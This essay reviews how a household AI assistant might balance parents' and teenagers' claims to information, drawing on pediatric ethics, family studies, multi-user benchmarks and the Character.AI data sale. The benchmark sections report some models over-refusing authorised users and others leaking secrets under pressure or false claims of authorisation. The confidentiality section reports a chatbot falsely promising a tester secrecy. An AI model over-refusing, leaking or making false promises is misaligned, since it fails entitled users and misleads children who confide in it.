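A bigger problem for families is that nobody in the example argues against telling the parents. Doing nothing is one of the house's options, but every argument concerns the police or the law. A pediatrician would also ask whether the marijuana use was dangerous enough to justify breaking a teenager's confidence. The software can't weigh that argument unless someone has supplied it, and the parents are more likely than a 15-year-old to write the family's norms.

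*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) uses the same case but adds the option of informing the teenager, which is closer to what a doctor would do first. Rautenbach and Keet also point out that the answer may depend on whom the house reasons for. If its sensors detect domestic abuse, a house that reasons for the whole family may call the police, while one that reasons for the abusive husband may protect him. An assistant that serves only the account holder would have the same problem if the account holder were the abuser.

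*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mature version, which ranks the parties only as a last resort. The software first checks whether the arguments settle the matter as they stand. If they don't, it combines norms from different parties. For instance, Karen's norms might require the assistant to tell her about emergencies but not define "emergency", while a medical body's norms count fainting as one. Together, these norms require the assistant to alert her when Beth faints. If a conflict remains, the software uses further rules, which someone also has to write, to decide which party has priority in that kind of situation.

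The main attraction of this approach is that the software can explain its decision by showing which argument it accepted and what defeated the others. A parent or teenager who disagrees can then point to the step they reject. A total of weighted scores is much harder to dispute. But the argument-based approach requires the parties to anticipate every sensitive situation, and Liao and colleagues accept that two or more answers may remain equally justified.

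*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the parties supply their norms in advance because a machine may have to decide too quickly to consult them. Supplying norms in advance makes sense for a manufacturer or a legislature, but it is often unnecessary in a home, where the assistant can usually ask Beth what she wants Karen to know before it answers Karen.

### How well do models follow rules at work?

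Today's assistants run on language models, which don't explicitly calculate weighted sums or build formal arguments. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on the Muses-Bench benchmark, which measures whether a model can follow rules that are already set. All of its scenarios take place in workplaces, and each simulated user has a job title and a level of authority, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive.

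In the instruction task, several people make requests at once. A chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The model has to pick the right instructions and carry them out. A program checks simple requirements such as a word limit.

In the access task, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database that the head of human resources may see but an engineer may not. The engineer keeps asking for up to ten rounds, and in some versions applies pressure, falsely claims to have authorization or uses role-play. In the third task, the model must find a meeting time that suits everyone, although some people don't mention all their constraints at first.

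| Model | Keeping information from unauthorized users | Serving authorized users | Scheduling a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept nearly every secret, but it also withheld information from many people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but leaked more secrets. In a family, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol might refuse to tell Karen when Owen's dental appointment is, while one like Claude Sonnet 5 might tell her something Beth had said in confidence. GLM-5.3 did well at both keeping secrets and being helpful, so a model doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

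Models also became worse at keeping secrets as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This decline matters more at home than in most offices, because a worried parent can ask the same question every evening for a month. Average scores can also make leaks look rarer than they are. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended its conversations with a privacy score of 78, but it had leaked something to at least one unauthorized user in 36% of them.

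GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. The conflict may not explain the whole drop. The researchers reran the conflict scenarios on four other models, giving each model only the top-ranking person's request. GPT-5.2 barely improved, from 77.3% with the conflict to 77.7% without it, although it scored 88.4% on compatible requests. For that model, the tasks in the conflict scenarios were apparently harder even without the conflict. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, improved from 60% to 71%. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't part of this check, so nobody knows how much of its drop came from the conflict.

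The meeting task gives clearer evidence that serving several people is difficult in itself. Yang and colleagues reran it with the same participants and constraints, but had one organizer speak for everyone. The same four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often. A family using an assistant to plan a weekend may get a better plan if one person collects everybody's constraints first.

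In another check, the researchers gave the most authority to someone with a junior job title and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on seniority despite its instructions. A household model that did the same might side with Karen even on matters the family had agreed to leave to Beth.

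Writing the rules more clearly didn't reliably help either. Adding a register of who everyone was and a procedure for resolving conflicts raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

These results apply only partly to families because they come from office scenarios. In every scenario, someone has already decided who outranks whom or who may open the salary file, so there is a right answer to score against. Yang and colleagues call their hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation" and want real authority to come from explicit policies that users can contest. Most families have no such policy, and a fair one would have to change as the children grew up.

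The benchmark also has no children in it, so a model never has to consider that following a user's instruction might be bad for that user. A model that fails Muses-Bench probably isn't ready to keep a family's secrets, but passing shows that it can follow a clear rule, which is only part of what the Doyles need.

### Putting the rules outside the model

If a model can't reliably follow an access rule, a developer can enforce the rule with ordinary software. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system that does this in four steps:

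1. A "gatekeeper" looks up each user's permissions before the model writes anything.
2. A "mediator" prepares a separate plan for each user, including whose goals take priority.
3. Separate "workers" answer each user. They run on the same model, but none of them sees another user's conversation.
4. A "compliance checker" searches each answer for protected information and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds any.

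They tested four models on two of the Muses-Bench tasks, with and without the system. With the system, every model had a perfect privacy score. The models also became more useful to people entitled to the information. A DeepSeek model's score for serving them rose from 0.60 to 0.99 out of 1, and an OpenAI model's rose from 0.26 to 0.59. The OpenAI model's accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 31% to 78%.

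The gains in usefulness are impressive, because a system that simply blocked more answers would have made the models less useful. The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks, because the checker blocks answers containing the same protected words and phrases that the benchmark counts as leaks. Before the checker ran, the DeepSeek model's privacy score was 0.93, about the same as without the system. If the Doyles' assistant had "panic attacks" on its list of protected phrases, it could still tell Karen that Beth finds the hour before school very hard. The checker wouldn't block that answer, and the benchmark wouldn't count it as a leak.

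Keeping family members' conversations apart is still a sensible starting point, since a worker that has never seen Beth's messages can't repeat them. But the software has to identify who is asking, and it may not be able to do that on the Doyles' shared tablet. The patient portals had the same problem when parents used their teenagers' logins.

Conditional confidentiality is harder to enforce this way than complete secrecy. Code can easily block everything Beth says from reaching Karen, but if there is an exception for serious danger, a person or a model must first judge whether Beth is in danger. Fan and colleagues give their system its permissions and priorities in advance, so their results don't measure how well it would make that judgment.

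### What household robots put first

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark closer to family life. Each of its 8,707 household scenes has an AI-generated picture from a robot's point of view, a description of the robot's task, and several actions it could take next. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying. The robot can clean the floor, which favors safety, or comfort her. The scenes include 59,612 possible actions in total, each labeled with the value it favors.

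The researchers tested ten models that roboticists use, all of which can interpret pictures and text. When the models chose freely, they tended to favor safety and fitting in with people's routines, and chose actions that protected privacy less often. An assistant that favors safety over privacy by default may tell a teenager's parents too much.

The models were also hard to steer away from their usual choices. They picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when the researchers told them to prioritize a value that their usual choice already served, but only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time when the requested value conflicted with that choice. Random guessing would have scored about 20%. Misunderstanding the options explains only part of this failure, because even when a model had correctly identified which value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction in only 16% to 29%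 of cases.

If the Doyles' assistant behaved like this, telling it to put Beth's privacy first might change very little. But most of the models tested were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the much larger models behind products like ChatGPT may follow such instructions better. Language models wrote the scenes, generated the characters' reactions, and labeled the actions, though the researchers checked samples. A tested model might have avoided some of the privacy-protecting actions because they were bad ideas in those scenes. The benchmark also doesn't focus on conflicts between parents and children.

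After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on 70% of the scenes, its success with conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it hadn't seen. On a benchmark unrelated to robots, its success at following a requested value rose only from 48% to 53.5%. The training taught the model to act on whichever value its instructions named. The researchers didn't test what it would do if Karen named safety and Beth named privacy.

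## What do parents and children want an assistant to do?

Someone has to decide in advance who may learn what, whether an assistant adds up scores, compares arguments or follows access rules. Families are the obvious people to ask, and a few researchers have done so, usually with small groups and often about hypothetical assistants.

### Privacy depends on where something was said

Beth told her pediatrician about the girls who torment her because she wanted help with her panic attacks. She would expect the doctor to tell a counselor but would feel betrayed if the doctor told her soccer coach. Under contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms under which someone shared it, even if the information isn't especially secret. As Levinson, McKinney and colleagues explain in *Our business, not the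 robot's* (2024), people's comfort with sharing varies with the setting, the kind of information, who is involved and who will have access.

On this theory, an assistant can't simply sort facts into private and public. If Karen mentions Owen's nut allergy while planning dinners, the assistant can tell a babysitter who asks what to cook, but it shouldn't tell an advertiser.

The theory is less helpful when two people assume different norms. Beth may think of her evening chats as a diary, while Karen may think she is entitled to see anything typed into a service she pays for. The family or the company has to settle which norm applies before the assistant can respect it.

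### One assistant or several?

Wen and colleagues studied 13 pairs of American parents and children, with the children aged 13 to 15. They interviewed each person separately for 20 minutes, then brought the pair back a week later for a two-hour session on what future AI agents might do at home. The families imagined agents acting as a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist. They didn't want these agents to share information automatically, even if one system ran them all. One father said that if the therapist knew something, the others didn't necessarily have "the same privilege of knowing it."

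Wen and colleagues used these wishes to design a system in which each agent would have its own memory. If something Beth had told the therapist would help the tutor, the tutor would have to ask her first, and it would receive only the relevant part. Over time the system would delete most information and keep what mattered for safety.

If Beth told the therapist agent something serious, it would explain why her parents needed to know and help her prepare to tell them. If she hadn't told them within an agreed time, the agent would tell them itself, and it would do so right away if there were immediate danger. Beth's pediatrician would do much the same, except that here the parents would decide what counted as serious. Karen could limit it to self-harm or include any mention of a boyfriend. Separate memories would therefore protect Beth's privacy from her tutor much better than from her mother.

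The children disagreed about whether they wanted an AI therapist. A 15-year-old girl liked the idea of having something to talk to every day, because some subjects were hard to raise with her parents. A 13-year-old boy told his mother that a "talking buddy" was stupid, although he also said AI wouldn't judge him.

In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) prefer one agent that mediates between everyone in the house, partly because several agents may fail to coordinate. They refined their design in a two-hour online workshop with 12 people. The design includes daily reports to parents on their children's activities, which they think can prevent family conflicts. The paper gives two different sets of figures for how well the single agent performs against several, so it doesn't settle which is better. Who can read the agents' memories may also matter more than how many agents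 there are.

### What do parents want to be told?

Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*. They showed each parent up to 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, all written by a language model, and asked what the parent would want to know about the exchanges.

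Twenty of the parents wanted an alert when the system flagged something worrying, and thirteen wanted to be able to read full transcripts afterward, so at least nine wanted both. Eight wanted summaries. More than half of the parents wanted full transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with Driscoll and colleagues' conclusion that parents mostly wanted to be involved only when something seemed wrong.

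Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. Each parent tended to want the same kind of access whatever the topic, which suggests that these preferences depend more on the child than on what the child discusses. Karen, for example, might want to read everything Owen asks but receive only alerts about Beth.

Many parents also wanted the chatbot to ask more questions, and fourteen wanted it to find out what a child meant in at least one of the exchanges. In one exchange, a child asks for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot refuses to help. The child might be planning a burglary or locked out of the house. Sixteen parents wanted the chatbot to direct the child to a person in some situations, most often a parent or another relative.

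The choice of exchanges may have made parents more anxious than usual. Driscoll and colleagues kept exchanges that four other parents found realistic but disagreed about most, including one in which a child asked how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. A parent who has just read that might want more access than she would after a week of ordinary homework questions.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used real conversations from Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated their chats. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology read excerpts and discussed when the app should involve a parent.

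The experts generally wanted to involve parents only in a crisis. They thought explicit talk of suicide or self-harm justified telling a parent, but sadness or loneliness did not. One expert would report any mention of suicide, as a counselor would, while another would respond to a passing mention by suggesting a hotline and tell the parents if the child kept bringing it up. Many of the parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. One parent wanted to know about even "the most minor conversation."

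The parents tended to react to single events, while the experts looked for repetition. Suppose Beth types one night that everyone would be happier without her. The parents would probably want to be told immediately, but some of the experts might wait to see whether she said it again. Waiting is dangerous if the first remark is the only warning, but alerting Karen to every bleak sentence could teach Beth not to write them. A clinician would ask Beth what she meant, and an assistant could do the same before anyone decides whether to tell Karen.

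Yu and colleagues classified parents who were also experts as experts, so the difference between the groups probably reflects professional training more than having children. The groups agreed that an alert should explain what happened and help the parent start a conversation, rather than just reproduce the chat.

### The conversations parents rarely mention

A parent can respond to an alert or a transcript only if something in the conversation stands out. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 posts from six forums for parents. All the posts mentioned AI companion apps or using AI for emotional or social purposes. A language model classified the posts, and the researchers checked its classifications against human judgments on a sample of 100.

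| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues think the difference comes from what parents can see. Late-night use leaves signs outside the chat, such as a tired child at breakfast. Explicit messages stand out when a parent reads the chat. A teenager's complaint to a chatbot about a fight with a friend may leave no outward sign, and the conversation looks like any other.

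This explanation is plausible, but the posts aren't enough to prove it. Parents usually post when something has gone wrong, and a mother who knows that a chatbot comforts her son has little reason to ask strangers for advice. The 5% figure comes from only seven posts, and some of the parents were writing about much younger children. The language model's labels also agreed only moderately with the human coders' labels on which posts described emotional support as a benefit. Some parents do know about this use, since 19% of their posts mention it.

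If Berkane and colleagues are right, parents would learn less than they hope even from full transcripts. Karen could read months of Beth's chats without realizing that Beth relied on them to get through the school week. She would be more likely to learn that by asking. Yet 39% of the parents' posts described restricting AI use, 37% described supervising it, often by reading chat logs, and 32% described talking to the child about it. One parent who read the logs already knew that her daughter was deleting chats.

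### When a family shares one account

Some parents can see their children's chats because everyone uses the same login. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (Alzahrani and Sharma, 2026) draws on interviews with eight Saudi children and teenagers, 13 parents and 10 teachers, and on 643 relevant posts and comments from Reddit and X. The researchers found that some people shared ChatGPT accounts to save money. A seven-year-old shared one with her mother, brother and sister. Some people bought access to accounts that strangers also used, and one buyer found a girl's pictures and medical information in the chat history.

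Sharing an account gave parents useful information. One mother learned from the chats that other children were bullying her child. Another child was uneasy about parents seeing the history and said ChatGPT shouldn't save chats because they might contain "personal stuff." The mother's discovery is a good argument for parental access, although a child who knows a parent reads the history may not write about bullying.

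The Saudi interviews also show a different idea of whose privacy is at stake, because in these families what one person discloses reflects on everyone. Parents told their children not to give ChatGPT family photographs or private family information. One teacher described a girl who had confided in ChatGPT about her parents' separation. An American researcher might ask whether the assistant should keep her secret from her parents, while her parents might say she had already broken the family's privacy by telling the assistant. Contextual integrity allows for both views because its norms come from the people involved, but a company that sells one assistant worldwide still has to choose a default.

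Alzahrani and Sharma conducted their first interview with a parent and child together, at the parent's request. The child's answers echoed the parent's, a problem that affects other research too. After that, they interviewed parents and children separately.

### When parent and child disagree

Levinson and colleagues brought parents and children together to see how families negotiate. They ran workshops at an American science museum with Haru, a small tabletop robot, and analyzed six families with children aged 7 to 11. Each parent and child answered yes or no to questions about what the robot should be allowed to do in invented situations, such as telling a girl's parents that she had eaten an extra cookie. Each family then went through the questions again and had to agree on the answers.

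Before talking to each other, parents and children agreed on about half the questions. The children said yes more often. The families' joint answers were mostly close to the parents' first answers, though parents were more willing to give way on subjects such as homework.

Some pairs who couldn't agree stamped the line between the two boxes to mean "maybe." A ten-year-old boy thought the robot should tell a teacher which math problems a child had missed, because that was quicker. His mother wanted the child to tell the teacher himself. The boy stamped between the boxes, a little nearer to yes, and called it "total justice." A research assistant suggested this option to at least one pair, but three children had also answered "maybe" when they filled in the booklet on their own.

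An assistant must either pass information on or withhold it, so it can't carry out a "maybe." But some of these answers contained a condition. One mother accepted a robot that could smell a rotting banana in a child's room but not one that would comment on dirty underwear. A household assistant could follow a limited permission like that, or ask the child each time before contacting a teacher.

Parents sometimes wanted the robot to report less to them than their children wanted it to. A seven-year-old girl was happy for it to report the extra cookie. Her mother refused, saying that a robot "doesn't need to tattle on you" and that she wanted to hear the truth from her daughter. Parents also thought about their own privacy. Another mother didn't want a camera in the kitchen because she might want to sneak some food or walk in naked.

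### Shared wishes and untested protections

The parents and teenagers in Wen's study agreed that AI shouldn't replace their conversations with each other. All the families in Levinson's workshop refused to let the robot tell a toy company what a child wanted. Parents and children differ more over who controls information inside the home. Teenagers in Wen's study wanted to discuss a problem with the AI before telling their parents in their own words. Their parents welcomed the idea, but many parents in the other studies wanted an alert or access to the chats. An assistant could satisfy both wishes by giving a teenager time to tell their parents before it alerts them, unless the danger is urgent.

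The evidence for any such arrangement is thin. Driscoll and Yu, whose studies provide the most evidence on alerts, didn't interview anyone under 18. The studies by Wen, Levinson, and Alzahrani and Sharma include 27 children in total, and Wen's American families were mostly white and well off. People are also poor at predicting their own behavior, as the surveys of girls at contraception clinics showed. A parent who supports a child's privacy in a research session may feel differently when the child is upset at home.

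Wen and colleagues haven't tested separate memories, or asking for consent before sharing information, in families' everyday use. Driscoll and colleagues didn't test whether children could get around the controls their parents asked for. Researchers could randomly assign families to assistants with different rules for informing parents, then compare what teenagers confide and how often parents learn of a real danger in time to help.

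## Which pediatric rules carry over to an AI assistant, and which do not?

Until researchers compare different rules for informing parents in real homes, companies have to borrow rules from fields such as pediatrics, which has used its own with families for decades. But those rules rely on things that a clinic has and a household assistant may lack. A doctor knows her patient's birth date, can see his face, can ask a colleague for advice, and can lose her license for misconduct.

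### Stating the limits of privacy first

Before asking anything personal, Beth's doctor explains what she won't keep secret. This works because a visit has a beginning, when she can explain those limits, and because she mostly decides whether to keep her own promise of confidentiality.

An assistant can state the limits of confidentiality more reliably than a busy doctor, but its conversations have no clear beginning. Beth may click through a notice in September, then open a conversation in March by writing about her panic attacks. The assistant would have to repeat the limits whenever the conversation turned serious, and by then she may already have said what she wanted to keep private.

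A promise of confidentiality is also harder for an AI assistant to keep. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the company stored its users' chats and trained its models on them. A doctor who said this would know it was false, but a model may have no information about what the company does with a conversation and has no control over it. Developers should therefore stop models from promising secrecy at all. The rule carries over, but an honest statement of the limits on confidentiality has to cover the company as well as the parents.

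### Giving the child private time

A parent who accepts a teenager spending 20 minutes alone with a pediatrician hasn't thereby agreed to hundreds of hours alone with an AI assistant. A teenager could spend 730 hours a year with a chatbot under the two-hour daily limit that California will make the default. The parent also knows when the private time with the pediatrician is happening, because she is in the waiting room.

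Teenagers also ask an assistant about more than their health. The main argument for keeping teenagers' medical care private is that some would otherwise avoid care they need. That argument applies when Beth asks an assistant about contraception or panic attacks, but it is much weaker when she asks for help with French or asks which of her parents is right about going to church.

This rule carries over only in part. Beth has a good claim to keep what she writes about her health and feelings private from Karen, subject to the usual exceptions. Karen has a good claim to know how much time Beth spends with the assistant, and a company could show her the hours without showing her what Beth wrote. Owen is too young for the rule to apply, since pediatricians don't start private time until early adolescence.

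### Leaving parents a wide range of choice

Pediatricians defer to parents because parents usually know the child, live with the consequences and are entitled to pass on their own values. These reasons don't depend on medicine, so they also apply at home, where they may be even stronger. A doctor who questions a diet for Crohn's disease is speaking about her own field, but no company has comparable expertise in the Doyles' bedtimes or religion. Parents can also switch pediatricians if theirs gives odd advice about discipline, but the same advice from ChatGPT may push millions of families in the same direction.

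Deferring to a parent makes less sense when the parent hasn't really made a choice. Jaylen's parents rejected infliximab after a doctor had explained it, but Karen may have left an assistant's memory switched on because she never opened the settings. In that case, the company made the choice.

### Overriding parents only for serious harm

An assistant can often refuse to help a parent without overriding him. If Paul asks it to write Owen a humiliating message about his spelling and it declines, Paul can still write the message himself. The assistant therefore shouldn't need to see a risk of serious harm before it declines. Contacting a relative or the police against the parents' wishes does override them, so the pediatric threshold, a risk of serious harm, is about right for that.

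The process for deciding whether a case meets the threshold doesn't carry over. A clinician who suspects serious harm can examine the child, talk to both parents and consult an ethics committee, and a court can make the final decision. An assistant usually has only one person's typed account, which may be a joke or part of a short story. A developer can use a second model to check the first one's judgment, but two models with similar training may make the same mistake. Human reviewers are more like a clinician's colleagues, but they have never met the family.

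Automated systems also make many mistakes. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a 2025 test of systems that screen young people's conversations with AI, in which even the best missed about a third of the risky exchanges. Newer systems may do better, but false alarms would still be a problem at this scale, unlike in a clinic, where a pediatrician who worries about a patient can ask him another question. Suppose a company screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 involve real danger. If its software catches two-thirds of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 670 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones.

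The order in which a company contacts people also matters. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the company will try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it can't, will contact the authorities when harm is imminent. Trying the parents first makes sense if they are asleep upstairs, but it could be dangerous if the teenager's father is abusing him. In that case, a doctor would go to the authorities first.

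### Seeking the child's agreement

Asking a child what he wants takes an assistant almost no effort. It can ask about much smaller matters than a hospital does, such as whether Owen minds if his mother sees his spelling scores, and it can explain the question as many times as he needs. As in a clinic, it should ask only if the answer can change what happens.

Judging whether a child is mature enough to decide alone is much harder for an assistant than for a doctor. A doctor assessing a 15-year-old at least knows her age, while an assistant has only a login and perhaps an age estimate. OpenAI said it would apply its under-18 rules whenever it was unsure of a user's age. That is a sensible precaution, but it treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old the same way, which a doctor wouldn't do.

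An assistant that has talked to Beth every evening for a year might have an advantage over a doctor who has met her three times, because it has seen more of her reasoning. But it is unclear whether a model could judge her competence soundly from those conversations, and Beth could keep rewording her request until she passed. For now, an assistant can seek a child's assent and apply age limits that a law or her family has already set, but it shouldn't declare her a mature minor.

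### Never lying to the child

The rule against lying carries over completely because it doesn't depend on knowing the child's birth date, holding a license or having an ethics committee. An assistant can also use the compromise that clinicians offer parents who hide a diagnosis from their child, which is to neither volunteer the information nor deny it.

For an assistant, honesty also includes being clear about what it is. OpenAI has rules on this, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. This matters because teenagers who think an assistant cares about them will probably tell it more.

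Honesty is also easier to check in an assistant than in a doctor, because testers can ask a model the same awkward question a thousand times before a child uses it. They should do this, since a false answer the model gives consistently will mislead every child who asks.

### Telling with the child's knowledge

When a doctor decides that Karen must know something, Beth is still in the room, so the doctor can let her choose how to say it, see how she reacts, and stay with her until her mother comes in. An assistant can only let her choose how to say it, as in the design by Wen and colleagues, which gives a teenager time to tell her parents herself.

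But Beth can close the app, unlink the accounts or switch to a chatbot her parents don't know about. If she is desperate, a warning that a parent will be told may lead her to act before anyone reaches her. The assistant should still warn her, but in an emergency it should alert the parent before or as it warns her.

### What a license and a short memory do

A doctor deciding whether to repeat Beth's secret knows that doing so for no good reason may lead to a lawsuit and a complaint to the licensing board, but a model has no career to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that people usually keep agents honest through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. It argues that these may work badly for AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

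The company behind an AI assistant does have something to lose. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, sued Character.AI in 2024 and later settled. Such lawsuits give companies a strong reason to be careful, but they come after the harm and may push a company to protect itself rather than the child. A company will tend to send too many alerts if it fears lawsuits over missed suicides, and too few if it fears lawsuits over privacy.

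Mistakes have longer-lasting effects when an assistant stores what a child tells it. A doctor forgets most of what a patient says and writes down only what seems medically useful, but an assistant may keep every word, including things Beth said at 15 that she would be embarrassed to see at 25. Her agreement at 15 shouldn't settle what the company keeps for the next ten years. If the company deleted most of her conversations after a few months, the assistant would be working under conditions closer to a doctor's, where the clinical rules work.

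### The company as a party

Hospitals also have financial interests, but they employ professionals who owe duties directly to the patient. The Doyles have no such professional between them and the company. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that one should ask for whom an AI system is aligned, since developers, companies, users and others it affects often want different things. A system may therefore do what the company wants and still serve Beth badly.

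Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how far those interests can diverge. The company filed in October 2026. Some of its intellectual property and engineers were going to Disney, which left its users' data as the main asset for creditors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder that had existed for one day. It tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until a judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

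The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some were conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm or eating disorders. Risk scores for users the company had flagged were also included, so data created as a safety measure was for sale too. Character.AI's privacy policy had said that the company did not sell personal information for money. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow that policy or delete a user's data on request.

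On December 2, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million from the same bidder. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says chats will move with the platform so users can keep using their accounts. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

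Excluding minors' accounts answers the most serious objection, but the sale may still include some children's conversations. A child who gave a false birth date probably counts as an adult, as does someone who wrote to a "therapist" at 16 and has since turned 18. The states' filing, which Hong (2026) quotes in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, specifically objects to selling chats that people wrote as minors.

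The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones points out that deleting a conversation doesn't prove that a model trained on it has lost the information. There is a precedent for deleting the models too. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission made the weight-loss company WW destroy the data its Kurbo program had collected from children under 13, along with any models built with that data.

When an American medical practice is sold, the federal privacy law HIPAA normally still protects its records. Chats with an AI companion usually have no such protection. Google and Amazon are much less likely than a failing startup to sell a family's conversations in bankruptcy, but they also gain from longer use and more data. A teenager's conversations are safest from a sale if the company has already deleted them and never trained on them.

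### Counselors, therapists and agents

In some ways, a school counselor resembles a household assistant more than a pediatrician does. She sees students throughout the year, hears about everything from grades to home life, and works for an institution with its own interests. Under the American School Counselor Association's ethical standards, she owes confidentiality primarily to the student but must balance it against parents' right to guide their children. Her role shows that someone can serve a child without being the child's doctor. But unlike a household assistant, she has professional training, a supervisor and other adults nearby, and she works only during school hours.

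Some family therapists treat the whole family as the client and have a no-secrets policy. They tell everyone at the start that they won't keep one member's secret from the others if it matters to the therapy. This policy would suit the Doyles' kitchen speaker or a shared family agent like Google's CC, because everyone would know that whatever they told it could be shared with the family. It would be a bad fit for Beth's own login, because she would stop confiding in it and might have no other private source of advice. The policy also depends on everyone, including Owen, hearing it in advance.

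The law of agency covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a broker who represents both the buyer and the seller of a house. In general, an American agent who serves both sides of a deal must tell each about the other, treat both fairly, and disclose facts that would affect either one's judgment, unless that person already knows them or doesn't want to know them. The duty to reveal who else it serves would be useful for an assistant. The duty to disclose relevant facts would be much harder to apply, because Karen would want to hear most of what Beth considers private. Human agents can ask both sides to agree to different terms, and can resign if either side refuses. Beth is too young to give fully binding agreement, and an assistant that resigned from the family would leave her with no answer. It can still decline one task and suggest that mother and daughter talk to each other.

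### Is the assistant the parents' tool?

On one view, a household assistant should do what the parents want and tell them whatever they ask. Parents have legal authority over their children and deal with the consequences when something goes wrong. Doctors may keep some secrets from parents because legislatures, courts and licensing boards have allowed it and can punish abuses. A company that keeps a child's secrets has mostly given itself that power. A tool that reports to parents is also predictable, so Beth could at least know that it would tell her parents whatever they asked.

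This is a good account of what an assistant should be for Owen. It works less well for a 15-year-old, who can take her questions to another chatbot that has no link to her parents. It also doesn't settle which parent the tool belongs to, and it fails badly if the account holder is the person hurting the child. Even people whom parents hire will refuse some instructions. A babysitter follows the parents' rules about bedtime, but she won't lock a child outside in winter because they told her to.

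### Does it owe the child duties of its own?

The babysitter's case suggests that who pays for a service doesn't determine whom the service must protect. Parents usually arrange payment for the pediatrician too. A company that builds an assistant for children to talk to invites their trust, and a child can't negotiate the terms. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since its principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals.

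The main objection is that a model can't be held to a duty, so the duty belongs to the company, which has other interests and may cite "the child's good" to replace the parents' values with its own. This risk is a reason to keep the list of duties short. The company shouldn't let its assistant deceive a child, help anyone seriously harm him, or expose his confidences without good reason, and it should make sure the assistant gets him help when he is in serious danger. Courts and regulators can check most of these duties without deciding how the Doyles should raise their children.

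### Should a child confide in it at all?

Some critics would go further and keep children from confiding in AI at all. Character.AI came close to this position in 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, as Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The evidence on safeguards gives the critics a strong case. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had only proposed protections against most of the risks. Few researchers had built them, and fewer had evaluated them. Saha and colleagues also cite research in which AI companions responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and pointed the teenager to relevant support in only 10%.

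However, children sometimes confide without planning to. A boy may mention, halfway through a history essay, that he hasn't eaten since Tuesday. An assistant that follows the rule and refuses to discuss it fails him, and some children have no adult they can safely tell. Those figures are also for AI companions, which companies design for emotional attachment, so general assistants may do better.

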